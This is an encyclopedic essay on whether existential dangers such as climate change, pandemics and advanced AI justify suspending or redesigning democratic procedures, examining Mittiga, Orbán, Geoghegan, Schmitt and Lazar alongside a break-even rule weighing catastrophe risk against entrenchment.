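# Existential urgency as an argument for suspending or redesigning democratic procedures

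## The argument and its premises

Governments facing grave danger have often suspended some ordinary democratic rules. Politicians, scholars and campaigners concerned with climate change, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that governments may have to do so again, or replace those rules permanently. Their argument rests on existential urgency, the claim that governments must act on an existential or comparably catastrophic danger sooner than ordinary democratic procedures allow.

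In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021), the political theorist Ross Mittiga argued that protecting citizens can justify "relaxing or suspending" some democratic processes and individual rights, and that the climate crisis may bring governments to that point. Mittiga meant this as a warning to act early enough that governments never face that choice.

In March 2020 Viktor Orbán, then prime minister of Hungary, was asking parliament for wide powers to rule by decree against Covid-19. He argued in a radio interview that "speed is of the essence" and that debates and long law-making procedures were too slow for an epidemic. The prime minister's office published the interview as *Prime Minister Viktor Orbán on the Kossuth Radio programme "Good morning Hungary"* (2020).

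In *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, the lawyer Thomas Geoghegan (2023) started from an estimate that AI had a 5 per cent chance of exterminating the human race. Geoghegan thought this was reason enough for the American president to declare a national emergency and put government-paid, non-voting directors on the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. If the Supreme Court ruled against the president, the president could still, in Geoghegan's view, ignore the ruling "in a true emergency".

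### The five premises

The case for departing from democratic procedure needs the same five premises whether it appears in a scholar's warning, a prime minister's request or a magazine essay.

1. Stakes: the danger is so great that averting it takes priority over democratic procedure.
2. Time: the danger will arrive, or become irreversible, before ordinary procedure can respond.
3. Failure: ordinary democratic procedure will not act in time.
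4. Efficacy: concentrated power would do better.
5. Containment: someone can end the departure from democratic procedure, and the departure costs less than the danger.

The premises about time and failure overlap but differ. If a danger will arrive in a week and passing a law takes a month, ordinary procedure fails for lack of time. But procedure can also fail when there is plenty of time, because a legislature never takes up the question or because voters reject the remedy. Together the two premises make up what lawyers and theorists treat as a necessity test, the requirement that no ordinary measure could meet the danger in time.

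A rough formula shows how the premises fit together. Let p be the chance of catastrophe under ordinary procedure, q the chance under concentrated power, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the expected harm from departing from ordinary procedure, including the risk that the departure never ends. If we simply weigh expected harms, departing makes sense only if (p − q) × L > C. The stakes premise concerns L. The time and failure premises are reasons to think that p is high, and the efficacy premise is that q is lower. If a government with extra powers would handle the danger no better than one without them, p − q is zero and the argument fails, however terrible the catastrophe. The containment premise is that C is small enough. The formula is crude, and some people will reject it entirely. Anyone who holds that no amount of safety outweighs a people's right to govern itself rejects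 the stakes premise, and so has no reason to consider the others.

Writers who appeal to urgency tend to concentrate on the stakes. Geoghegan's essay does better by also addressing time, containment and failure, but its argument about failure has a gap. On time, Geoghegan offered an analogy with 1939, when the atomic bomb also seemed years away. On containment, the executive order would expire after a year unless renewed (a sunset clause), and Congress could override it at any point. To show that ordinary procedures would fail, Geoghegan argued that the profit motive prevents AI companies from pausing by themselves. That is a reason to doubt self-regulation, but it does not show that Congress could not have passed a law.

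### Existential risk and the other terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, unrecoverable loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition in 2002 and refined it in 2013. Toby Ord, another philosopher, later described it as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) trace this history and object to a consequence of Bostrom's definition. Bostrom tied humanity's potential to reaching the highest feasible level of technology, so a billion years of sustainable and equal life without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. They suspect that most people would find this hard to accept. They also doubt that anyone knows enough about how societies and the Earth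 system work to clearly distinguish existential catastrophes from merely global ones.

That doubt matters here because people have never limited the argument from urgency to extinction. Covid-19, for example, did not threaten to end humanity. Researchers disagree about whether climate change could, and Cremer and Kemp think it is more useful to ask how much climate change adds to the overall likelihood of extinction. This is why the definition of existential urgency includes the phrase "comparably catastrophic", which people can invoke more often the more loosely it is defined.

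The second half of the definition of existential risk creates a difficulty for the argument's defenders, because a permanent loss of prospects need not kill anyone. A despotism that nobody could ever remove would plausibly qualify, and one could arise through entrenchment, when people hand over power in an emergency and never get it back. C may then contain a loss of the same kind as L, so an advocate cannot dismiss every political harm as small just by pointing to the enormous value of the future. Cremer and Kemp raise a version of this worry about Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, in which he argues that some future technologies might call for ubiquitous surveillance and policing. They point out that an authoritarian state could take over such a system.

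Democratic procedures are elections, legislation by an elected assembly, judicial review (the power of courts to strike down unlawful acts of government), and the rights of speech and opposition that make these meaningful. Suspension means setting some of them aside temporarily, with the declared aim of restoring them. Redesign means permanently changing who decides or how, for example by giving power to experts, to citizens chosen by lot, or to representatives of future people.

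A state of emergency is a formally declared legal condition in which the executive gains powers it lacks in normal times. These are called emergency powers, whether they come from the declaration or from an emergency statute. In an earlier *Good Morning Hungary* interview, on 13 March 2020, Orbán described the Hungarian version with unusual frankness as a situation regulated by the constitution in which normal constitutional rules are "effectively suspended or bypassed". Such suspension is nearly always partial. The Hungarian parliament, for example, kept sitting in 2020, as the government's spokesman Zoltán Kovács insisted in a defence of the emergency law for Euronews (2020).

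### From declarations to redesign

Departures from ordinary procedure range from purely verbal to permanent, and the closer a proposal is to permanent, the more its advocate has to prove.

Declarations with no legal force are the mildest case. Many of the climate emergency declarations by parliaments and city councils are of this kind. Senator Bernie Sanders's description of AI as a national emergency in December 2026 also had no legal force, because only the president has the power to declare one, as Gioino (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. A symbolic declaration leaves ordinary procedures in place and is usually meant to prompt action through them. Justifying one requires a serious danger and some reason for haste.

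Other emergency powers are delegated by a legislature through statute. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets an American president declare an emergency and then use powers that Congress has written into other laws. The act does not define an emergency. After President Trump declared one in 2019 to pay for a border wall, Zachary Fine reported in the New Statesman that 31 of the 58 emergencies declared under the act were still in effect. In January 2025 Trump promised help "through emergency declarations, because we have an emergency" to the companies behind Stargate, an AI data-centre project, according to The American Presidency Project. Two days later he told the World Economic Forum that such declarations would let new power plants go ahead "without having to go through years of waiting", as Utility Dive reported. The emergency in this case was a shortage of electricity for AI, and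 Trump wanted to build faster, whereas Geoghegan had wanted the same kind of powers to slow the technology down.

The argument is easier to make when emergency powers have been delegated, because an elected assembly has already agreed that some cases call for fast executive action. Its proponents must then show only that the case at hand is covered by the powers the assembly granted. Geoghegan read the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, as covering any technology with a military use. The Civitas Institute, a research institute at the University of Texas, argues that Congress did not write that act or related emergency provisions with AI in mind, and that the president therefore has no legal basis for vetting AI models before their release. Both sides have to address the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman, who had seized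 the steel mills during the Korean War without congressional approval. The Civitas Institute takes the case as a warning about undefined presidential power. Geoghegan argued that the case was different because steel mills pose no threat to the existence of the state.

A formal state of emergency of the European kind goes further, because it can affect the rights of the whole population. Fine recounts that the one France declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015 lasted almost two years and allowed police raids and house arrest without judicial oversight. At this level, questions of efficacy and containment become hard to avoid, and the Hungarian law of 2020 shows how much can depend on drafting. According to Social Europe's *The coronavirus and the quarantining of Hungarian democracy*, Article 53 of Hungary's constitution lets the government issue emergency decrees after a disaster,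 but they lapse after 15 days unless parliament authorises their extension. The new law gave the government emergency powers for an unlimited period. The magazine D&T reported in *The Law to Give Government Extra Powers Takes Effect* (2020) that opposition members asked for a 90-day limit and the governing party refused.

The Hungarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Responding to the UN* records Orbán's reply that parliament could withdraw the powers at any time. Kovács added that the constitution requires special measures to end once the threat has passed. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele (2020), in *Orban's Emergency*, called the same powers dictatorial. Whether or not they were dictatorial, powers that parliament may revoke differ from powers that expire, because they continue by default. The decision to revoke them would also have rested with a two-thirds majority belonging to the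 prime minister's own party. Under the 15-day rule, by contrast, the government has to ask parliament for an extension.

Some emergency action falls outside the law altogether, because the executive takes it without authority or against a court's order. Lincoln is the usual example. In April 1861, as Fine notes in the New Statesman, Lincoln called up an army of 75,000 and paid millions in public money to private citizens who were helping with the war, all without Congress's approval. He then defied Chief Justice Taney over the suspension of habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a court examine the detention. Geoghegan quotes Lincoln's justification, which was that he would break his oath as president if he let the government be overthrown in order to keep a single law. Anyone who argues this way must defend all five premises and a further one, that the emergency powers already on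 the statute book are not enough. If the president has misjudged the danger or the remedy, nobody is left to correct the mistake, because the president has decided to ignore the institutions that might have stopped it.

The argument for permanent redesign requires that democracy fail indefinitely at a whole class of problems, not just in one crisis. The political scientist William Ophuls concluded in the 1970s that ecological scarcity had doomed liberal democracy and that "we need a completely new political philosophy and set of political institutions". Andrew Dobson recounts this in openDemocracy's *James Lovelock* and quotes Ophuls, who expected that the new order might restrict full participation in politics to people competent to make prudent ecological decisions. Containment also changes, because nobody plans to end the departure from democratic procedure, so the new arrangement must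 be worth living under permanently.

Redesign can also spread power more widely. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly govern the pace of frontier AI. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the AI companies and national governments. Such a reformer can accept that existing institutions are failing and still reject the efficacy premise outright.

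### Speed, inability and refusal

Fine argues that speed is the most common reason democracies have given for strong executive emergency powers. During the First World War, a British member of parliament defended quick trials in military courts as "the speedy vindication of the law". In 1933, Franklin Roosevelt cited the importance of "undelayed action" when he asked for a "temporary departure" from the normal balance between president and Congress to fight the Depression. Fine also claims that democracies have survived only by resorting to anti-democratic measures in crises. The history supports the weaker claim that democracies that used such measures survived. We don't know how they would have fared otherwise, so we can't say that the measures saved them.

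Speed is an attractive justification because it does not appear to override the public's wishes. Orbán said that the government already had a general right to enact every measure it wanted, and wanted only to enact them swiftly. If a government needs only speed, one possible reply is to make democratic bodies faster. Fine suggests representative emergency committees that could vote instantly, since technology can now reach lawmakers anywhere. Karen Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, writes that "the AI emergency is upon us" and, as the title indicates, seeks a faster form of democracy in response.

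However, the complaint that a democracy cannot act in time often hides a different complaint, that it will not act. It cannot act in time if its procedures take longer than the danger allows. It will not act if those procedures have led to a decision against acting, or would if anyone used them. A leader who acts because parliament cannot meet may be doing what parliament would have wanted, but one who acts because parliament has refused is overruling it.

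The border wall is a plain case of refusal, because Congress had time to consider the money and did not grant what Trump asked for. Much of the climate argument has the same structure. Mittiga's evidence that democracy obstructs climate policy includes the Washington State voters who rejected a carbon tax in a referendum and the French protesters who forced a retreat on fuel taxes. Lord Sumption, a former UK Supreme Court judge and a critic of emergency government, agrees with Mittiga about the facts. He told the online magazine IAI that electorates will not endorse a significant reduction in consumption until catastrophe is so imminent that everyone agrees on drastic measures.

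Hungary in 2020 offers mixed evidence on whether parliaments act too slowly in an emergency. The government tabled its emergency powers bill on 20 March and needed a four-fifths vote to fast-track it. The opposition withheld that vote, so the bill passed under the ordinary procedure on 30 March. Parliament could therefore legislate within ten days, and the delay came from a disagreement about the terms. But ten days is a long time in an epidemic, and Orbán complained in the meantime that the order closing the universities had expired.

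In an intermediate case, the public supports action but the institutions block it. Sumption says the United States' legislative process makes controversial measures almost impossible to pass, "however necessary and however widely supported", and calls this a standing invitation to undemocratic methods. Overriding a blocked legislature is easier to reconcile with majority rule than overriding a majority, though whoever does the overriding has an obvious interest in confusing the two.

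Mittiga asks what a government should do if most citizens decide, democratically, not to deal with an emerging existential threat. The people who would suffer most may be too young to vote, not yet born, or citizens of another country. It is far from obvious that a majority may put those people's lives at risk, so its refusal to act does not settle the matter. But a defender of emergency power who argues this way gives up the modest claim that such power only does sooner what voters would have done anyway. The defender must instead show that the voters are wrong, that their error would be catastrophic, and that whoever overrules them will judge better.

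## Whether preventing catastrophe takes priority over democracy

Voters normally have the right to decide even when they are badly mistaken. A government that overrules them to prevent a catastrophe needs a reason to put their safety above their right to decide, and the stakes premise is the claim that such a reason exists. Its defenders have argued either from what gives any government the right to rule, as Mittiga does, or from how much would be lost.

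### Living and living well

Mittiga divides legitimacy, a government's right to rule, into two parts. Foundational legitimacy depends on keeping people safe. Besides providing soldiers and police, a government must ensure that people have food, water and shelter, prevent avoidable catastrophes and bring relief after disasters. It must also be able to keep doing so, which means that the government of a peaceful and prosperous country can still lack foundational legitimacy if it is undermining the country's future security.

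Contingent legitimacy rests on using power in ways the governed find acceptable. Today that mainly means democracy and rights. Mittiga calls it contingent because the standard varies between cultures and periods. In the seventeenth century, for example, Robert Filmer defended monarchy by tracing the right to rule to descent from Adam. The standard also becomes less strict in a crisis. During Covid-19, liberal democracies postponed elections and restricted movement, and Mittiga observes that governments often take such measures in emergencies without putting their basic legitimacy in question.

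The idea that safety is fundamental goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common power live in a war of all against all. Hobbes thought they should accept any power able to end that war, and the stronger the better. He knew that a ruler without limits might do great harm, but he thought it much worse to have no such ruler, which meant "perpetual war of every man against his neighbour" (quoted in Mittiga). Mittiga thinks a legitimate government has to provide more than safety, at least in reasonably favourable conditions. He also points out that Hobbes never makes clear who may judge whether the sovereign is protecting anyone.

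Mittiga turns to the British philosopher Bernard Williams for a correction. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, Williams (2005) called the securing of order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation the "first" political question, because people must solve it before they can solve, or even pose, any other. Solving it is necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. A state must also meet what Williams called the Basic Legitimation Demand by offering each person it coerces a justification of its power. The ability to coerce people is not a justification, and their acceptance of one doesn't count if the coercion produced it.

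Mittiga argues that when the two kinds of legitimacy conflict, the foundational kind, which concerns safety, comes first. In normal times they don't conflict, and people hardly notice the foundational kind. In an emergency, though, elections, rights or legislative procedure may stop a government from acting fast enough to keep people safe. If the government respects them anyway and society collapses, they are lost too, since nobody can then run a fair election or enforce a right. Borrowing from Aristotle, Mittiga says that foundational legitimacy is about living and contingent legitimacy about living well, which requires being alive. When a government cannot provide both, legitimacy may therefore permit or even require it to suspend democratic procedures.

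The political scientist Macartan Humphreys identified a gap in this reasoning in the blog post *Democracy and Climate Action*. Humphreys reconstructed the argument from two premises. The first is that a policy incompatible with a society's survival is not legitimate, and the second is that in some emergencies every non-authoritarian policy is incompatible with survival. It follows only that non-authoritarian policies are illegitimate in those emergencies. To conclude that authoritarian policies are legitimate, Mittiga needs another premise, such as that some policy is always legitimate. He can't say that whatever ensures survival is legitimate, because he agrees with Williams that safety is usually not enough for legitimacy. Without another premise, it remains possible that nobody has the right to rule in a bad enough emergency.

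Mittiga's theory could supply an answer. If standards of acceptable power vary with circumstances, an emergency may have a less demanding one, and he suggests that limits on emergency power could temporarily provide a basis for contingent legitimacy. A government that kept within those limits would then have both foundational and contingent legitimacy. On this reading the limits are essential to the theory, because without them Mittiga's position would be the same as Hobbes's.

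### Mittiga's limits and his warning

Mittiga adapts his limits on authoritarian measures from theories of just war and political violence. The measures must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work quickly enough or on a large enough scale, and they must be reasonably likely to end the crisis. They must also be proportionate, meaning that the government uses them only as far as the crisis demands and only in relevant areas of policy. He mentions the dictators of the Roman Republic, whose powers the Senate regularly assessed and renewed. These conditions largely match the premises about time, failure, efficacy and containment, so even for Mittiga, high stakes alone do not justify authoritarian measures.

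A government could observe every limit and still be authoritarian in Mittiga's sense, meaning that it restricts rights, is undemocratic and concentrates power in the executive. In his climate change examples, a government might restrict meat-eating, censor climate disinformation, disqualify candidates who have a history of climate denial or significant ties to polluting industries, or set up an institution able to overturn referendums against carbon taxes.

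These examples differ in a way that matters for proportionality. A rule about diet is intrusive, but voters could still vote out the government that made it. Disqualifying candidates limits who can replace the government, which makes it harder to correct a mistaken judgement about what the crisis requires. Mittiga says such measures could last until the credible threat of emergency had passed. He also expects climate change to be disruptive for a long time, so in practice a suspension on these terms could be hard to tell from a redesign.

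Mittiga can call the argument a warning because it concludes only that legitimacy may require lifting democratic constraints if they prevent an adequate response to a grave threat. He leaves it to empirical researchers to establish whether authoritarian government does better. He also denies that results excuse everything. In the television version of *The Handmaid's Tale*, a commander of the theocracy that has overthrown the American government boasts of cutting carbon emissions by 78 per cent in three years, and Mittiga says no environmental policy could legitimate a regime that enslaves women.

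But a warning of this form can be used to justify authoritarian rule when the facts change. Humphreys notes that anyone who accepts the premises and believes the emergency has already arrived should conclude that authoritarian government is legitimate now. The political theorist Nomi Lazar worries that such arguments give rhetorical tools to "the naïve or nefarious political entrepreneur", and thinks Mittiga's case for necessity fails at every step. In a 2025 exchange with Lazar and Jeremy Wallace, Mittiga denied advocating authoritarianism. His contribution, *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025), restates the limits. The denial is fair to what he wrote, but it doesn't settle how a government that wants to act quickly would read it.

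### Objections to putting safety first

Many philosophers think democracy matters for reasons besides its results. Mittiga cites Allen Buchanan, who argues that nobody may wield political power over equals unless each of them has an equal say in who holds it. If Buchanan is right, a government that cancels an election wrongs its citizens even if it saves their lives. Some people would also rather risk their lives than give up their freedom. Mittiga discusses Patrick Henry, who demanded liberty or death at Virginia's revolutionary convention in 1775. Mittiga replies that Henry was attacking authoritarian power used in normal conditions to maintain an artificial peace, whereas Mittiga's own argument applies only when suspending democratic procedures is necessary to meet a serious and credible threat.

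This reply addresses Henry's situation better than his principle. A person who would rather die than live without liberty can accept that the danger is real and still hold that view. Humphreys can easily imagine a conception of legitimacy that lets a people knowingly endanger its own survival for the sake of something else. Mittiga's claim that there can be no "democracy of desolation" is a stronger argument. Unlike a soldier who dies for a free country, a people that dies out to keep its elections does not preserve what it died for. That is a strong answer where the alternative is extinction or total collapse, but a much weaker one where most people would survive and could govern themselves again afterwards.

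The weakness comes from treating what must come first as what matters most. Parents must eat to look after their children, but many would go hungry so that their children could eat. Their own food takes absolute priority only when they would otherwise starve. Matthias Brinkmann (2025) makes a similar point in a review of *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, the 2024 book in which Mittiga developed the theory. Mittiga describes scarcity so extreme that people can meet their basic needs only by denying others theirs. Brinkmann finds it plausible that ordinary morality no longer applies in those conditions. But climate change might make people much poorer and politics much harsher without causing such extreme scarcity. A patient who will soon die without a drastic change of life has little to decide, whereas one who faces a somewhat worse life may reasonably judge some pleasures worth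 the risk. In milder cases like these, Brinkmann says, we have to weigh safety against other goods, and Mittiga doesn't explain how.

Brinkmann also doubts that the two kinds of legitimacy can stay separate. Every society tolerates some crime and disorder, and how much it should tolerate depends on what its citizens find acceptable. The same goes for climate risk. If ten years without elections would cut the chance of collapse from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, science can't settle whether a country should make that trade. Somebody has to judge, and contingent legitimacy requires making such judgements in ways people can accept. If so, Mittiga's priority rule is useful only after a society has decided what level of danger counts as a failure of safety.

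A government with emergency powers may also become a danger itself. Hobbes and Williams both saw this, and Williams stressed that the state must not become part of the problem it exists to solve. Mittiga agrees, citing Chile in October 2019. The government sent militarised police against peaceful student protests over a rise in metro fares, and police violence drew far larger crowds. The government then declared martial law and imposed severe curfews. Mittiga considers these measures illegitimate because the government was the real source of the danger and could have restored calm by other means, such as negotiation, social reform or even a modest apology.

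The theory's verdict on Chile is clear, but the Chilean government also said that it was responding to a security threat, and Mittiga's principle did not stop it. People need some way to find out whether such a claim is true. For Williams, the original reason liberals recognise a right to free speech is that citizens and others need to know whether the state is meeting the Basic Legitimation Demand. Censorship during an emergency therefore removes one of the ways people could discover that the state protecting them has become a threat. Mittiga's suggestion that governments might justifiably censor climate denial is hard to reconcile with this part of Williams's argument.

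Some critics deny that safety and democracy conflict. An article on ZNetwork accepts Mittiga's two terms but argues that Western states already lack contingent legitimacy, and that this is why they fail to protect people from climate change. According to the article, nearly all decisions about what to eat and where to travel affect the climate, so no policy can work without people's willing consent. If this is right, there is no conflict for Mittiga's priority rule to settle in the case of climate change. But the objection would show only that overriding democracy is ineffective in that case. The rule could still hold for dangers that a government can meet without much public cooperation.

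### The size of the loss

The other defence of the stakes premise doesn't need a theory of legitimacy. *The Case for Tyranny*, a blog post by the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020), sets out an argument he considered hard for libertarians like himself to answer. Suppose humanity could last another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time, each living for 80 years. That comes to 100 trillion future lives. A decision that adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century then carries an expected loss of 100 million lives, even though most people would laugh at a risk that small.

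Huemer combined this with a prediction that, as inventions become cheaper and more powerful, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything, and that among billions of people somebody will want to. Controlling only the most dangerous technologies may fail because nobody can foresee them all, and defence tends to cost more than attack. The remaining option on his list was to monitor everyone all the time, especially government officials. He then asked readers to suggest a better alternative.

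Longtermists give great weight to the interests of people who do not yet exist, and because there could be so many of them, this reasoning can justify almost anything. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley point out that one prominent longtermist argument implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices. They conclude that democratic governments cannot use this argument to guide policy. They also think that nobody needs it to make the case for prevention, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on the effects governments usually count, already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk. If that case is strong enough to persuade a legislature, a government needs the longtermist argument only to justify going beyond what its citizens would accept.

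Huemer's calculation is also incomplete because it counts only the loss from extinction, which is one of several ways humanity could lose its future.

### Permanent tyranny

In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which it never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form with little or no value. Porter and Gibbons's *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* also counts permanent universal oppression as an existential catastrophe, although it uses existential risk to question John Rawls's view that justice requires democracy.

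The economist Bryan Caplan had already written a chapter on this danger, *The totalitarian threat*, for a 2008 volume on global catastrophic risks. He estimated that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he quoted his guess that there is a 5 per cent chance of a world totalitarian government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand years or more. He found it particularly frightening that exaggerated fears of doom could become the rationale for a world government, which then turned totalitarian. He wrote that people who call on countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat".

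Caplan was not predicting that climate policy would end in dictatorship, and he told frightened readers that they were taking him too seriously. There are also good reasons to be cautious about assuming such a dictatorship would be permanent. Caplan noted on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. The Chinese government loosened its control over daily life after Mao. A permanent tyranny would have to avoid whatever ended or softened these regimes, perhaps by having no foreign rivals or by watching everyone at once.

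Some proposals for preventing catastrophe include those features. In the "High-tech Panopticon" that Bostrom imagined, everyone on Earth wears a device that constantly records sound and video for an AI to scan. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, argues that giving a global government such power would probably increase existential risk overall. A world state that steered all research could make a mistake and hold to it for a long time, with no independent researchers free to develop a remedy. When a reader objected that Bostrom also recognises the dangers of surveillance and totalitarianism, the author conceded that Bostrom was only describing a reason in favour of such a state, which other reasons might outweigh.

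Anyone who defends suspending democratic procedures to prevent a catastrophe must also count the chance that humanity loses its future to a tyrant, rather than only to a virus or AI.

### A break-even rule

We can make this comparison by refining the earlier formula. Let c0 be the chance of catastrophe if ordinary procedures stay in place and c1 the chance if the government suspends some of them. Suspension also adds a chance e of entrenchment. Let v be how bad entrenchment would be relative to the catastrophe, so v is 0.5 if entrenchment is half as bad.

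If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss without suspension is simply c0. With suspension it is about c1 + e × v. Suspension therefore lowers the expected loss only if

c0 − c1 > e × v

The left side is the safety gained, and the right side is the political risk taken on. The rule is approximate because the two disasters may both occur. If the catastrophe kills everyone, no one would remain to suffer oppression, so the right side should be slightly smaller, at (1 − c1) × e × v.

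Suppose, for illustration, that suspension would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8 per cent but add a 5 per cent chance of entrenchment. If entrenchment is half as bad as the catastrophe, the political risk equals 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the two-point gain, so suspension fails the test. (Leaving out cases where both occur reduces the risk to 2.3 points, which is still too much.) If the chance of entrenchment is 2 per cent, the political risk falls to one point and suspension passes. The break-even chance is about 4 per cent.

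| Chance of entrenchment (e) | Badness relative to catastrophe (v) | Political risk (e × v) | Result for a two-point cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 points | Fails |
| 2% | 0.5 | 1 point | Passes |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.5 points | Passes |
| 2% | 2 | 4 points | Fails |

Because v is a ratio, the absolute size of the catastrophe does not affect the comparison. Higher stakes increase the value of preventing extinction and the harm of risking tyranny by the same factor. This greatly weakens arguments like Huemer's. On his figures, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 100 million lives. But if permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction, adding a one-in-a-million chance of tyranny is as bad as losing 50 million lives.

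Much then depends on v, which people may disagree about even if they agree on every fact. If we count only people alive today, most of them would probably choose life under a harsh regime over death, which makes v fairly small. If we count all future generations, a permanent tyranny might waste nearly as much of the future as extinction would, and v would approach 1. It could exceed 1 if life under the regime were worse than no life at all. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against treating the value of the future as all or nothing, partly because different groups may end up dividing its resources. That leaves room for intermediate values of v.

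The kind of entrenchment matters even more. A government that keeps its emergency powers in one country does not rule all of humanity, and voters, rebels or a rival party may eventually remove it. Compared with human extinction, that outcome might have a v of 0.001. Even a 50 per cent chance of it would add only 0.05 points of political risk, so suspension would easily satisfy the rule. The same regime looks much worse when compared with a pandemic that kills millions but from which humanity recovers, because that catastrophe is much smaller than extinction. The rule is therefore easiest to satisfy when a national government uses temporary powers against a real threat of extinction, and hardest when a global authority that cannot be removed claims to be preventing a disaster that humanity would survive.

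Defenders of suspension can reasonably reply that e must be only the chance of entrenchment that suspension *adds*, since catastrophes can also destroy democracies. Mittiga thinks a severe enough climate crisis could one day make abandoning liberal democracy completely the only way to prevent political collapse. In that case, a limited suspension now might reduce the danger of a permanent one later, and e could even be negative. This is possible, but a government that relies on this argument has to show both that the later danger is real and that the suspension would remain limited.

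### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out harm done while the government holds its extra powers. A government may detain innocent people, censor true reports or cancel an election, and then return every power on time. To include these harms, we could add a term r to the right side, so that the gain in safety has to exceed e × v + r. In the example that passed, the margin was one percentage point, so r would have to be less than 1 per cent as bad as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is extinction, that limit would still allow very serious abuses, which many people will take as a reason to distrust the method. For Buchanan, an equal say is a condition of justified rule, so a government may not trade it for a slightly lower risk, however favourable the calculation. The rule also doesn't account for how the harm is distributed, and those who lose their liberty may gain little of the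 safety.

The inputs are also very hard to estimate. There are no data comparing how civilisations with and without elections fare when they face extinction. Ord's estimate of total existential risk over the next century, which Porter and Gibbons report as about one in six, and Caplan's 5 per cent are both considered judgements. Caplan's figure also can't be used for e, because it covers every route to world totalitarianism over a thousand years rather than the risk added by a single suspension. There is more historical evidence for estimating e, including how often emergency powers outlast their emergencies and how often democracies decline under them, but past cases provide little evidence about a permanent global regime.

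Ord defends putting numbers on such risks anyway, and says he would "love to be pinned down" so that others can see where his estimates need improving. That seems right, since anyone who recommends suspension already assumes something about these quantities. But small errors matter a great deal. In the example that passed, suspension cut the risk from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. If the true figure under suspension were 9 per cent, the gain would only just offset the political risk, and no available method can reliably distinguish 8 per cent from 9.

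The choice of comparison can also introduce errors. The chance c0 should reflect the best that ordinary procedures could achieve, including an accelerated vote or a better law. An advocate who compares suspension with doing nothing will exaggerate the benefit. In a real emergency, the estimates would often come from the government that wants the powers, which has an interest in a high c0 and an e close to zero.

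## What counts as an emergency and who decides

The argument from urgency depends on the claim that ordinary procedure would take longer than the danger allows, and somebody has to judge whether that is true. Legal theorists have disagreed for a century about whether rules can govern that judgement.

### Schmitt and the exception

The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that the law cannot define an extreme emergency in advance. The book opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By an exception, Schmitt meant a danger to the state so grave that someone needed unlimited authority to meet it, including the authority to suspend the whole legal order. He considered this much rarer than the situations that call for a curfew or an emergency decree.

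Schmitt argued that lawmakers can write general rules for situations they can imagine, but can't anticipate the details of an extreme emergency or list everything a government might have to do to end it. In his view, a constitution can at most name the person who may act. If no other institution can check that person, he decides both whether an extreme emergency exists and how to end it, and this makes him the sovereign. Schmitt added that legal rules presuppose normal conditions, because "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos." Whoever decides whether conditions are normal therefore also decides whether the law applies.

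Schmitt's example was Article 48 of the 1919 German constitution, which let the president declare an exception and let parliament demand an end to the measures at any time. Schmitt thought that, despite this check, the president's powers were unlimited until parliament intervened.

Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's extrajudicial killings of political opponents. Scholars still dispute how closely his earlier theory is connected with that choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains. The entry also gives replies to the theory itself. Lawmakers can set conditions for declaring an emergency and limit what a government may do in one. In many Western democracies, nobody can in practice suspend the entire law, yet it would be strange to conclude that those countries have no legal order.

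Schmitt would answer that conditions and limits written in advance will not fit an emergency nobody foresaw. That gives lawmakers a reason to write the rule broadly and to let someone act before anyone else has approved, but no reason to make the same person the final judge of whether the action was justified. No statute lists every attack that a person might have to fight off, and courts still judge afterwards whether someone who claims self-defence used reasonable force. Schmitt's argument does hold as a point about power, because a president who commands the army and ignores the courts will not stop because a constitution has named reviewers.

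### Lazar on accountability

In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, Lazar argues that the normal rules still apply in an emergency. Governments restrict rights for the sake of order every day, for instance when they imprison people for crimes. In an emergency they restrict rights further, which Lazar calls "a shift and not a sea change", but rights keep their force and leaders remain answerable for what they do. She also thinks the language of exceptions is dangerous in itself, because if no rules are in effect, politicians can do anything without breaking one.

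Lazar thinks nobody can define an emergency exactly. She proposes recognising emergencies the way doctors diagnose most diseases, from a critical mass of symptoms. The main symptoms are urgency and scale. A threat is urgent if it can't wait the years that policy and legislation normally take. Scale is the number of people it is likely to affect. A man's heart attack is an emergency for him but not for the state, unless a power grid failure has shut all the hospitals. Borderline cases will remain, and Lazar wants institutions to lean towards caution in them. These cases don't mean that a sovereign must decide what counts as an emergency, since people also argue about the meaning of equality without demanding that a sovereign settle it.

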